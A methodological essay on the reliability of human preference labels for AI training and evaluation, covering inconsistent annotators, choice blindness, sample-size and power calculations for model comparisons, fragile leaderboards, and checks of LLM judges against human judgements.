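In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered to differ only in wording.

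| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

About as many people changed their ratings sharply on the security prompts as on the reactor prompts. On the security prompts, the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so a team could get a stable average by asking more people. On the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points, and asking more people would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

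One person who rated the first reactor prompt 100 rated the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a constructed preference, though it might be an accidental error. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between a prompt that mentions ignoring alarms and one that mentions suppressing an automatic shutdown.

The equivalent test for preference pairs is to reword the question or both responses without changing their meaning. If rewording changes which response is preferred, the label depends on something it wasn't meant to record.

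### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked how removing the less consistent annotators affects the harm labels. They measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, and divided this by how much that annotator's ratings varied across random groups of prompts. A low ratio means that the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

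Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others. At least by this measure, the inconsistent annotators therefore differed systematically from the rest, rather than making random errors around a shared view. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators changes the majority label, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts.

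The details of Li and colleagues' simulation suggest a smaller effect than the headline figure. They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority label. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half gave a different label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The headline figure may be the sum of the two, 28 of 150, or 18.7%. The study also focused on borderline prompts, where labels are more likely to change than in an ordinary dataset.

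A more serious problem with the ratio is that it can make careful annotators look inconsistent. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator should give different ratings to prompts on the same theme. An annotator who distinguishes a worried parent's question about child harm from a predator's will look less consistent, and have a lower average, than one who rates everything on that theme at 100. Removing the more careful annotator would make the labels harsher without necessarily improving them.

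A team also could not identify the inconsistent annotators from their backgrounds, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Li and colleagues found that background does have a small effect on the harm ratings themselves. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. Traits alone explained 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model included interactions between traits.

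### Objections to the case against annotators' preferences

Lapses in annotators' attention could explain most of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among annotators who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies depend on the content and wording. This reply is only partly convincing, because someone can pass a check and still drag a slider carelessly, and annotators are likely to be most careless with greetings, where most of the supposed non-attitudes occur.

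Contradictions may also average out over thousands of labels, though Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they won't if they all skew the labels in the same direction. Their main evidence is the link between inconsistency and low harm ratings, which may partly reflect how they measured inconsistency. The shift on the reactor prompts illustrates the problem more directly, but it is only one pair.

A more technical objection is that existing statistical models can already handle unreliable labels by giving each annotator or pair its own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are useful for weak preferences. If someone chooses response A 75% of the time because she slightly prefers it, a reward model can learn from that. But it should not learn from her choices if she picks A that often because it is usually on the left, and the noise level alone doesn't distinguish the two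 cases.

Thurstone's model implies that an annotator who contradicts herself on a close pair may still have a weak preference, so self-disagreement doesn't prove that she has none.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common non-attitudes are in large preference datasets or whether removing them would produce better models. They accept that human feedback may matter less if developers train more on tasks with checkable answers, but they expect it to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

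### When annotators don't notice a swapped choice

Psychologists have another way of testing whether people know their own preferences. They ask people to choose between two things, secretly switch the two, and ask them to explain their choice. Failing to notice the switch is called choice blindness. In an experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

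*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether 50 annotators would object when asked to explain a choice they had not made. Each annotator judged 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response, stated that the annotator had selected it as the better one, and asked why. Four times per annotator, the page showed the response they had rejected. The annotators objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

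One annotator chose a response that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with the name Lucifer. The page then showed her the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate.

Noticing a swap depends on remembering the text, so missing one doesn't show that the annotator's first choice was arbitrary, or that most preference labels are. An annotator could read two unfamiliar answers, correctly prefer the more accurate one, and forget the wording as soon as she has clicked. She might make the same choice every time she saw both responses. Another annotator could pick at random and still spot the swap immediately because she has an excellent memory.

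The explanations also suggest that many annotators retained something of their original preference.

| What the explanation referred to | Swaps |
|---|---|
| The annotator said that the response was not the one she had chosen | 18 |
| Features of the response that she had originally chosen | 69 |
| Features of the swapped response | 42 |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 |

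In the 69 cases in the second row, annotators gave reasons that fitted their real choice even though the page showed the other response. Some annotators may also have noticed the manipulation and said nothing. Nine who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. People working for pay may assume that a website has made an error, or that objecting will take extra time.

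Language models sorted these explanations first. Wu reports that manual checks followed, but suggests that independent human coding would give more confidence. More importantly, Wu didn't show annotators the same pairs again, so we can't tell from the experiment whether their choices were stable. Wu also didn't ask how strong their preferences were, so we can't tell whether swaps are harder to notice on close pairs.

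In the same study, the annotators' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. This simpler result raises more doubt about the labels. The low agreement could reflect weak preferences, opposed preferences or a change in instructions since 2022, but it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

The swaps do show that the reason someone gives after a choice may not be its cause. In 42 cases, annotators had rejected a response but then defended it by describing its features. Wu also recounts an older experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned its position. Asking for reasons is therefore a poor way to detect position bias.

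### A procedure for diagnosing a split

A team can combine these tests in a small follow-up to its main study.

1. Select some close pairs and add a few pairs with an obviously better response. Someone who contradicts herself on the obvious pairs is probably careless or confused. Someone who does so only on the close pairs may just have weak preferences.
2. Show each person some of the pairs again, ideally in another session. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items in between, so that people don't simply remember their answers.
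3. Reverse the order of the responses in half of the repeats. An annotator who always clicks on the left will agree with herself 100% of the time if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed.
4. Offer a tie option, and ask those who choose a response how much better it is.
5. Ask for a reason while both responses are still on the screen, and ask which words in the response influenced the choice. This makes it harder to defend the wrong response by mistake.
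6. Word the question differently for some of the annotators, for example by asking which response is "more helpful" or which "assists the user more effectively".

The repeats needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items. In their example, 500 extra judgements at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but at these rates an annotator would have to judge roughly 200 to 400 pairs. HelpSteer2's annotators judged about 75 each, according to *Diverging Preferences*, so each would have supplied only four to six repeats. With so few, a team can estimate self-agreement for the group but not for individuals.

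Even 20 repeats give only a rough idea of one person's reliability. Someone clicking at random between two responses will match her earlier choices on 14 or more of 20 repeats about 6% of the time. Excluding an annotator because of a small difference in this score would be unwise, especially if the responses in her repeated pairs were more similar than those in other people's.

The results are most useful in combination.

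| What the team finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly ties and slight preferences, with repeats matching about half the time | No preference, or a very weak one | Record a tie or the vote share, not a winner |
| Strong preferences on both sides, which people repeat and explain in conflicting ways | Opposed preferences | Keep both views, and decide whether the product should follow one of them |
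| Repeats match in the same order but not when reversed | Position bias | Discard those annotators' choices on close pairs, or average over both orders |
| Choices change when the question's wording changes | Constructed preferences | Define the criterion more clearly and collect new labels |
| Choices are stable, but the reasons show that people mean different things by "better" | Different interpretations of the question | Ask about accuracy, tone and length separately |
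| Some people contradict themselves even on obvious pairs | Carelessness or confusion | Check the instructions and review those annotators' work |
| A few people point to an error that nobody else mentions | A missed difference | Check the claim against a reliable source |

The causes in the second and fifth rows can produce identical votes, ties and repeats. If Ana always chooses the more informative response and Carla always chooses the more comforting one, they may disagree about what a good response is, or they may have understood "helpful" differently. A clearer question will remove the difference in interpretation but not the disagreement about what a good response is. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that consistency checks can't detect differences of interpretation, and recommend interviewing some annotators about how they read the instructions.

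For a single important pair, asking ten people twice may be enough to identify two groups with firm, opposite preferences. If the team reverses the order of the responses the second time and all ten people click at random, nine or more of them will repeat their choice only about 1% of the time. But ten people are far too few to distinguish a weak preference from none. Someone who chooses response A 60% of the time will repeat her choice 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference, and detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 5,000 repeats. If most people share the weak preference, the ordinary vote share will reveal it much sooner, because 60% is much further than 52% from an even split.

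## Deciding how many judgements a close comparison needs

The number of judgements a team needs depends on whether it wants to know which of two models people prefer overall or which of two particular responses. To compare models, the team can collect one vote on each of many prompts, and random mistakes on individual pairs will largely cancel. To label a single preference pair, it has to ask many people about the same two responses.

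Labels can be good enough to rank models but unreliable for individual pairs. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the labels from crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref, where two of each judged every pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs, but both groups' labels ranked the dataset's six models in the same order.

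Jha attributes the reversals to the choice of annotators, but chance could produce as many. If every annotator, expert or not, picked the more popular response 82% of the time, two panels of two would contradict each other on about 9% of the pairs where both panels were unanimous.

### Comparing two models

Suppose people prefer model A on a share p of prompts, so the preference margin δ is p − 0.5. The team collects n judgements, each on a new prompt, with no ties. If the models are equal, A's share of the votes will vary around 50% with a standard error of about 1/(2√n). At the 5% significance level, the team can declare a winner only if the share is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

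The team also wants a good chance of passing that test when A really is better. For a 90% chance (90% power), A's true share has to lie 1.28 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed result falls more than 1.28 standard errors below its mean 10% of the time. The margin must therefore equal 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2}{4\delta^2} = \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

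| True win rate | Margin | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 545 | 731 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,575 |

Halving the margin between two responses quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether LLM judges favour their own answers, gives 114 observations as the number needed to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power.

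These counts leave out ties. If 21% of judgements are ties, which is typical of near-tie comparisons on Chatbot Arena, the team has to collect about 925 judgements to get 731 that pick a winner.

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and putting it into the formula. In Lee's example, model A wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, so the full study needs 731. But a pilot that small is too imprecise for this, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 70%. People may prefer A by a wide margin, in which case 70 judgements would be enough, or they may prefer B. It is safer to budget for the smallest margin that would matter in practice. If nobody would change a decision over a 52% win rate, there is no reason to pay for the 6,575 judgements needed to detect it.

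A study that is too small can also exaggerate the margin when it finds a winner. With 200 judgements, a result is significant only if one model wins at least 57% of them. If A's true win rate is 52%, every significant result in A's favour will put A about 7 percentage points or more above an even split, over three times the true margin of 2 points.

The team should fix the number of judgements in advance. If it tests the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as one test is significant, the chance of declaring a winner between two equal models rises from 5% to about 14%.

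### New prompts or more people per prompt

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but judgements of the same pair are correlated, because a response that one annotator likes will probably appeal to another. If m people judge each pair and wins are evenly balanced, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)κ times as many judgements, where κ is Cohen's kappa between annotators.

If people agree 73% of the time (a kappa of 0.46), having three people judge each pair raises the number of judgements needed for a 60% win rate from 263 to about 505, spread over 168 pairs. With 55% agreement, which is more likely on close pairs, kappa is 0.10 and the number rises only to about 316. Repeated judgements therefore waste less money when people disagree more, but for comparing two models, a judgement on a new prompt is always at least as informative as another judgement on an old one.

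*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) appears to give the opposite advice because it studies a different task, in which simulated models had to match people's ratings of each item. Using simulated human ratings based on datasets of toxic and offensive text, it found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than covering more items. On a metric such as the average error, a poor estimate of what people think about an item adds noise to both models' scores. A team that only wants to know which model wins more votes doesn't need an accurate estimate for each prompt.

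Judgements by the same annotator are also correlated. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) points out that earlier sample-size calculations ignored this, although most annotators rate many items, and recommends using more annotators per item. Even a weak correlation matters when each annotator judges many pairs. If each annotator judges 100 pairs and her judgements have a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because she slightly favours the wordier model, the team needs about twice as many judgements as it would if they were independent.

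A flaw that affects every judgement, such as a confusing instruction, is worse. If every pair of judgements has a correlation of 0.001, no number of them can provide more information than 1,000 independent ones. Lee calculates that 90% power for a margin of 0.05 requires 1,051 independent judgements, so the team could never reach it.

### How common near-tie comparisons are

Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 votes that picked a winner, and to all 15 pairings of the six models in MT-Bench. The figures in brackets are the numbers of judgements needed for 90% power.

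| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median margin | 0.321 (26) | 0.285 (32) |
| Margin at the 25th percentile | 0.190 (73) | 0.187 (75) |
| Margin at the 10th percentile | 0.082 (395) | 0.047 (1,175) |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 6 of 34 (18%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Median margin among those pairs | 0.072 (506) | 0.037 (1,878) |

Lee claims in the abstract that "most comparisons" have small margins and need far more judgements than people usually collect. The table doesn't support this. The median Arena comparison needs 26 judgements and has at least 200, and a comparison at the 25th percentile of margin needs only 73. Lee also argues that most comparisons are "diffuse", meaning that the difference between the models doesn't come mostly from a few types of prompt. The abstract seems to combine this with the finding about small margins, but a diffuse difference can still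 be large.

The estimates for the close comparisons are also very uncertain. If the model pairs were independent, 6 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 8% to 34%, and 3 out of 15 with 7% to 45%. Lee's confidence interval for Arena's 10th-percentile margin runs from 0.057 to 0.186, which corresponds to between 76 and 809 judgements. For MT-Bench it runs from 0.007 to 0.230, which corresponds to between 50 and over 50,000 judgements. The 1,878 in the table comes from the middle of three model pairs, so it is an example of how many judgements a near-tie comparison can need, not a typical number.

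Lee suggests that the median margin is large because people keep voting on pairs of models that are clearly different. Comparisons between a model and its next version, which developers often care about most, may well be closer. This is plausible, but the 34 pairs can't confirm it. The formula doesn't depend on these data, so a team that expects a 52% win rate still needs thousands of judgements, even if such comparisons are rare.

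### Choosing which prompts to use

A team can save judgements by concentrating on the types of prompt where the models differ most, when a few types account for most of the difference. Lee studied a two-stage method for doing this, which first spreads a small share of the judgements across every type and then puts the rest on the types with the largest apparent margins. The alternative is proportional allocation, which gives each type a share of the judgements that matches how common it is. Lee proves that when the differences are spread evenly across types, no method can do much better than proportional allocation in the worst case.

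Lee then tried both methods on existing votes. Because Arena prompts rarely recur, Lee grouped them into broad types, for example by language. With these groups, the two-stage method didn't improve the average chance of detecting a difference and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, it raised that chance from 6.7% to 8.1%, which is still far too low to be useful.

Focusing on some types of prompt can reduce the number of judgements needed, but the result applies only to those prompts. Suppose a fifth of prompts are about coding, people prefer A on 75% of those, and they are evenly divided on the rest. A's overall win rate is 55%, which takes about 1,050 judgements to detect, whereas detecting A's advantage on coding prompts takes only 42. But if B were better on all the other prompts, more people might prefer B overall. Lee's proof doesn't rule this out, because it uses squared differences,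 so A's advantage on one type of prompt and B's on another add up instead of cancelling.

Lee also argues that curated prompts make differences easier to detect. As evidence, Lee reports that preferences vary about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench (median variances of 0.102 and 0.066). But Arena has only one vote per prompt, so A's win rate on each prompt is either 0% or 100%, and any randomness in the voters' choices counts as variation between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes on many prompts, and averaging them removes some of that randomness. Some of the difference in variance could therefore come from the number of votes rather than the prompts.

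Lee's other evidence is mixed. At all three percentiles in the table above, margins are smaller on MT-Bench than on Arena. But when Lee drew samples of 50 judgements, the median result was 6.6 standard errors from an even split on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena. Judging by the number of samples, this test seems to have covered about 146 Arena pairs instead of 34, which may explain the discrepancy.

### Three ways of counting ties

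Lee also checked how the treatment of ties affects the number of judgements needed. At the 10th-percentile margin, a comparison needed 186 judgements when Lee dropped ties, 300 when each tie counted as half a win for both models, and 385 when every tie counted against whichever model came first in a fixed order. All three numbers are about a quarter higher than the 149, 239 and 304 that Lee's formula gives for the reported margins, and Lee doesn't explain the difference.

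Counting ties as half-wins need not raise the number of judgements required, despite the increase from 186 to 300. Suppose that out of 1,000 judgements, A wins 385, B wins 315 and 300 are ties. If the team drops the ties, A has 55% of 700 votes, which is 2.65 standard errors above an even split. If it counts half-wins, A has 53.5% of 1,000, which is also 2.65 standard errors above an even split. The margin is smaller, but so is the standard error, because a tie always adds exactly half a point. The result falls to 2.21 only if the team uses a standard error that assumes all 1,000 judgements are wins or losses, as Lee's formula does.

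Counting ties against one model can change the winner. In this example, A would have only 38.5% of the votes if every tie counted as a loss for A. This is a reasonable way to test whether most people actively prefer A, but a poor way to estimate the margin, because the result depends on which model the ties count against.

### Labelling one pair

The label for a single pair is reliable if the panel's majority picks the response that most of the wider population would pick. How often that happens depends on how divided the population is.

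| Share preferring the more popular response | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 5 is right | Panel size needed to be right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | About 163 |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | About 41 |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 9 |
| 84% | 93% | 97% | 3 |

The last row corresponds to 73% agreement between annotators if all pairs are equally hard. In a real dataset, labels on the closest pairs are much less reliable than that. When 55% of annotators would prefer one response, going from three annotators to five raises the chance that the majority picks it by only 2 percentage points. Even a unanimous vote of three is weak evidence, because all three annotators would pick the more popular response 17% of the time and the less popular one 9% of the time.

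The team needs even more people to show that the preference is real than to pick the likelier side. The formula for comparing models applies here too, with different people in place of different prompts, and gives about 1,050 people for a 55% share. Few pairs are worth that effort, and even 100 people give a vote share accurate only to within about 10 points either way.

In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected data that could test these predictions. Japanese listeners chose the better of two Japanese versions of an English recording, usually with three listeners per comparison. To check whether three were enough, the researchers had all 20 listeners judge 30 of the comparisons, but they don't report how often a majority of three matched the majority of 20.

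Their published figures do allow an estimate, for the 14 of those comparisons that were in the test set, of how often three listeners drawn at random from the 20 would match the full panel's majority. On ten, at least 16 of the 20 listeners chose the same recording, and three listeners would match the majority at least 91% of the time. On the other four, the majority had between 11 and 15 votes, and three listeners would match it between 58% and 86% of the time.

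Huo and colleagues also report that a randomly chosen listener agreed with the panel's majority 85.8% of the time across the whole test set. Combined with their counts of unanimous and split votes, this implies that the majority averaged about 82% of the vote on the 14 comparisons. Panels of three would then be right between 86% and 93% of the time on average. That is a good result for the dataset as a whole, but the closest comparisons are much less reliable.

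### Why a null result doesn't show that two models are equal

Suppose model A wins 104 out of 200 judgements. The result isn't significant, but it doesn't show that the models are equally good. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 59%, so people could still clearly prefer A. If A's true win rate were 56%, a study of this size would miss the difference about 60% of the time. Lee recommends reporting such results as underpowered and stating the smallest margin the study could reliably have detected. For 200 judgements, that margin is about 0.11, or a win rate of 61%.

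To claim that the models are equivalent, the team needs a different test. Before seeing the data, it decides how large a difference it will ignore. If it chooses 3 percentage points, it has to show that A's true win rate is above 47% and below 53%, with a one-sided test at the 5% level for each bound. The team can do both tests at once by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 47% and 53%.

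If the models are equal, the number of judgements needed for 90% power is about 2.71 divided by the square of the largest difference the team will ignore.

| Win rates that count as equivalent | Judgements needed if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 1,082 |
| 47% to 53% | 3,006 |
| 48% to 52% | 6,764 |

More judgements are needed if one model is slightly better. If its true win rate is 51%, it takes about 5,350 judgements to show that the rate lies between 47% and 53%. A team that only wants to know whether a cheaper model is noticeably worse needs just one of the two tests. If the models are equal, that test takes about 2,400 judgements to rule out a win rate of 47% or less for the cheaper one.

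Two models can also be significantly different and equivalent at the same time. If A wins 51.5% of 10,000 judgements, the 90% confidence interval runs from 50.7% to 52.3%. The whole interval is above 50%, so people prefer A, but by less than the team said it cared about.

Equivalence also holds only on average across prompts, so someone who uses the models only to write code may still have good reason to choose one of them.

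### How few votes can change a ranking

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* gives a method for finding the votes that a ranking depends on most. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two language models' Bradley-Terry scores, removes the most influential votes, and refits the Bradley-Terry model to confirm that the order has changed.

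In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes from the GPT-4 era, removing two votes changed which of two versions of GPT-4 came first. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets are especially influential because a vote changes a model's score more when the result is less expected. A loss with a 5% probability under the Bradley-Terry model lowers the score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent.

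On MT-Bench, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The researchers suggest that expert annotators and carefully written prompts made this ranking more robust. A wider gap between the top two models could also explain the difference, since the researchers found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close. Rankings in other fields can be fragile too. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games from a dataset changed the top-ranked team.

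The percentage of votes whose removal would erase a lead can make a large dataset look less reliable than it is. In a direct comparison of two models with n votes, a lead is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.96√n votes. With a million votes, that is 1,960 votes, so removing 0.2% of the votes, all of them wins for the leader, could erase a statistically significant lead. But the two votes in the Arena result are far fewer than chance alone would produce, so the Arena votes don't establish which version of GPT-4 people preferred.

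More votes won't remove the differences between groups of voters. In Jha's analysis of MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points. Jha estimates that two models less than 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the annotators change. The chance that at least one model changes rank is 28% on a leaderboard of six models and 86% on a leaderboard of ten, if the ten are evenly spaced over the same range of win rates. These estimates are based on changes in the win rates of only six models, and some of those changes must be sampling error. But if experts and ordinary users really prefer different models, a leaderboard needs a separate ranking for each group.

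## Checking LLM judges and reward models against human judgements

Few teams can pay for thousands of human judgements every time they compare two models. Most collect a smaller set once and use it to check an LLM judge or a reward model, which then makes the later comparisons. They usually report the overall percentage of preference pairs on which the judge or reward model picks the response that people preferred. That percentage can be high even if it does no better than chance on close pairs, because most pairs in a typical sample are easy.

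### A check that keeps close pairs separate

The sample needs enough close pairs to measure the judge's accuracy on them. If 5% of a dataset's pairs are close, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, and a judge that gets 8 of those right could have a true accuracy on close pairs anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The team should deliberately add close pairs to the sample and, if it also wants an overall accuracy figure, weight the results to match the dataset's real proportions.

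Text similarity is a poor way to find them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which argues that language models give much the same answers to open-ended prompts, treats a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign that two answers have converged. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. Disagreement among several LLMs is probably a better guide. It will miss pairs on which every model makes the same mistake, so part of the sample should still be random.

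Suppose five people each have to choose the better response in every pair. Researchers can use three people's choices to sort the pairs, calling a pair clear if all three agree and close if they split 2 to 1. They then check how often the LLM judge or reward model matches the fourth person's choice, and how often the fifth person does. They repeat this with the five people in different roles and average the results.

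The human judgement used as the target has to be excluded when sorting pairs by how clear the preference is. Otherwise, some pairs would count as clear only because the target happened to match the other human judgements, which would make people look better than the machine.

Here are invented results for 1,000 pairs.

| | Pairs | Judge matches the held-out person | Another person matches the held-out person |
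|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 95% | 94% |
| Close | 200 | 50% | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 86% | 87% |

The judge looks nearly as good as a person in the bottom row, but on close pairs it does no better than chance, while people still agree with each other more often than that. If the team then compares a model with its next version, and 80% of the pairs are close, the judge will match a person 59% of the time, whereas another person would do so 67% of the time.

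The sorting is rough because three people sometimes agree by chance, which puts some close pairs in the clear group. More people per pair would sort them better. Rotating the roles doesn't create new pairs, so the margin of error on the close row is still based on 200 pairs and is about 7 points either way.

If annotators can call a tie, the LLM judge or reward model must be able to as well, and the team has to count ties the same way in the human and model judgements. The team can let an LLM judge answer "tie". A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so the team has to choose a score gap below which it will count a pair as tied. It should choose that gap using separate data, because a gap tuned on the test pairs will make the reward model look better than it is.

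The team can also check the probability that a reward model predicts for each pair through the Bradley-Terry formula. Among pairs with a prediction of 55%, people should choose the higher-scored response about 55% of the time. A reward model can pass this test on close pairs even though its accuracy on them is low, which is unavoidable when people barely agree.

### Results by level of human agreement

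Published breakdowns of this kind are still uncommon, and the clearest recent ones come from tasks other than choosing between two responses. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a set of conversations written by professional scriptwriters. Language models wrote alternative versions of each turn. Five annotators rated how closely each version matched the scriptwriter's in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable thing to say. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

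| Annotators who gave the winning rating | Judge answering yes or no | Judge rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| Three or four of five | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Both judges agreed with the winning rating much more often when the annotators were unanimous. The 0.755 is harder to interpret, because a judge that always said "yes" would do as well if three quarters of the correct answers were "yes". When five people answer a yes-or-no question, at least three must agree, so the two-of-five group can only have come from one of the finer rating scales. For that group, a judge with two possible answers has an easier task than the annotators had.

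In a pilot study, Subasic and colleagues asked annotators which of two replies was more reasonable. Annotators struggled to choose when both were reasonable, so the team switched to a yes-or-no question. This was a sensible way to get cleaner labels, but it means UPHELD can't be used to measure how well a judge ranks two reasonable replies.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared LLMs with a held-out human annotator. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies that classify texts, for example by whether a text discusses taxes. The three authors, all PhD students, and 13 LLMs labelled every text using the same written rules. For each text, the researchers held out one student's label. They called the text clear if the other two students agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared each LLM's label with the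 held-out one.

| Studies | Agreement on clear texts | Agreement on ambiguous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With three students and two possible labels, whenever the other two students disagree, the held-out student must agree with one of them and so belongs to the majority. The 0.66 in the right-hand column is therefore the rate at which LLMs agreed with the majority on texts that split the students 2 to 1. If every possible division of opinion were equally common among the texts, a fourth person would agree with the majority about 60% of the time. On this rough comparison, the LLMs did about as well as another person would have.

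The LLMs also disagreed more on the texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues measured this disagreement with 2p(1−p), where p is the share of LLMs that gave a text the label. The measure is 0 when all the LLMs agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the studies with higher human agreement, its average rose from 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous to 0.250 on texts where they split. Disagreement among LLMs can therefore help a team find hard cases. But a vote of 11 to 2 would give roughly 0.250, so the LLMs were often nearly unanimous on texts that divided the students.

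Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the students less than the LLMs did. If a team checks a judge against hurried crowd workers, a low score may reflect the workers' mistakes rather than the judge's.

### Did a judge agree with people more than they agree with each other?

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ReFigBench* that an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, agrees with a person more often than two people agree with each other. AI agents rebuilt 1,000 diagrams from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides, and GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100. People compared pairs of slides, choosing one or calling a tie. When a person chose a slide, GPT-5.4 had given that slide the higher score 72.4% of the time. When two or more people judged the same pair, they agreed 59.1% of the time.

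However, the comparison between the two figures depends on how ties were handled, which may differ. The 72.4% covers the 2,990 judgements in which a person chose a slide and leaves out 1,280 ties, or 30% of the total. The 59.1% comes from 154 shared pairs, and Fan and colleagues don't say how they handled ties there.

| Comparison | How ties count | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and person | Left out when the person called one | 72.4% |
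| Judge and person | As a third answer | 50.9% to 52.6% |
| Two people | Not stated | 59.1% |

The middle row shows a range because it covers three rules for counting the judge's scores as a tie: equal, within 2 points, or within 5 points. If the 59.1% was also calculated with ties as a third answer, it can be compared with the middle row, and people agreed with each other more than the judge agreed with them.

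The figures suggest that it does. If people agreed only 59.1% of the time on pairs without ties, the agreement ceiling would be at most 71%, slightly below the judge's 72.4%. This isn't proof, because 154 pairs give a margin of error of about 8 points, and the shared pairs may have been harder than the rest. With that margin, the gap between 59.1% and 52.6% could also be due to chance. The data therefore don't establish whether the judge or a second person better matches a human annotator.

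Fan and colleagues' figures are more useful for deciding when to trust the judge. They grouped the judgements by the gap between the two slides' scores, first using scores from a single run of the judge and then using the average of three runs.

| Gap between the scores | Agreement, one run | Agreement, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 58.2% | 60.7% |
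| 5 to 10 points | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

When the gap was under 2 points, the judge's choice barely predicted what a person would choose. A team could send those pairs to people and use the judge for the rest.

Averaging three runs raised overall agreement from 72.4% to 75.1%, but part of that gain also comes from how ties were counted. The 75.1% excludes 39 judgements on which the average scores were equal. The single-run groups add up to all 2,990 judgements, so ties there were apparently counted as misses. If the 39 are counted as misses too, agreement after averaging is 74.1%.

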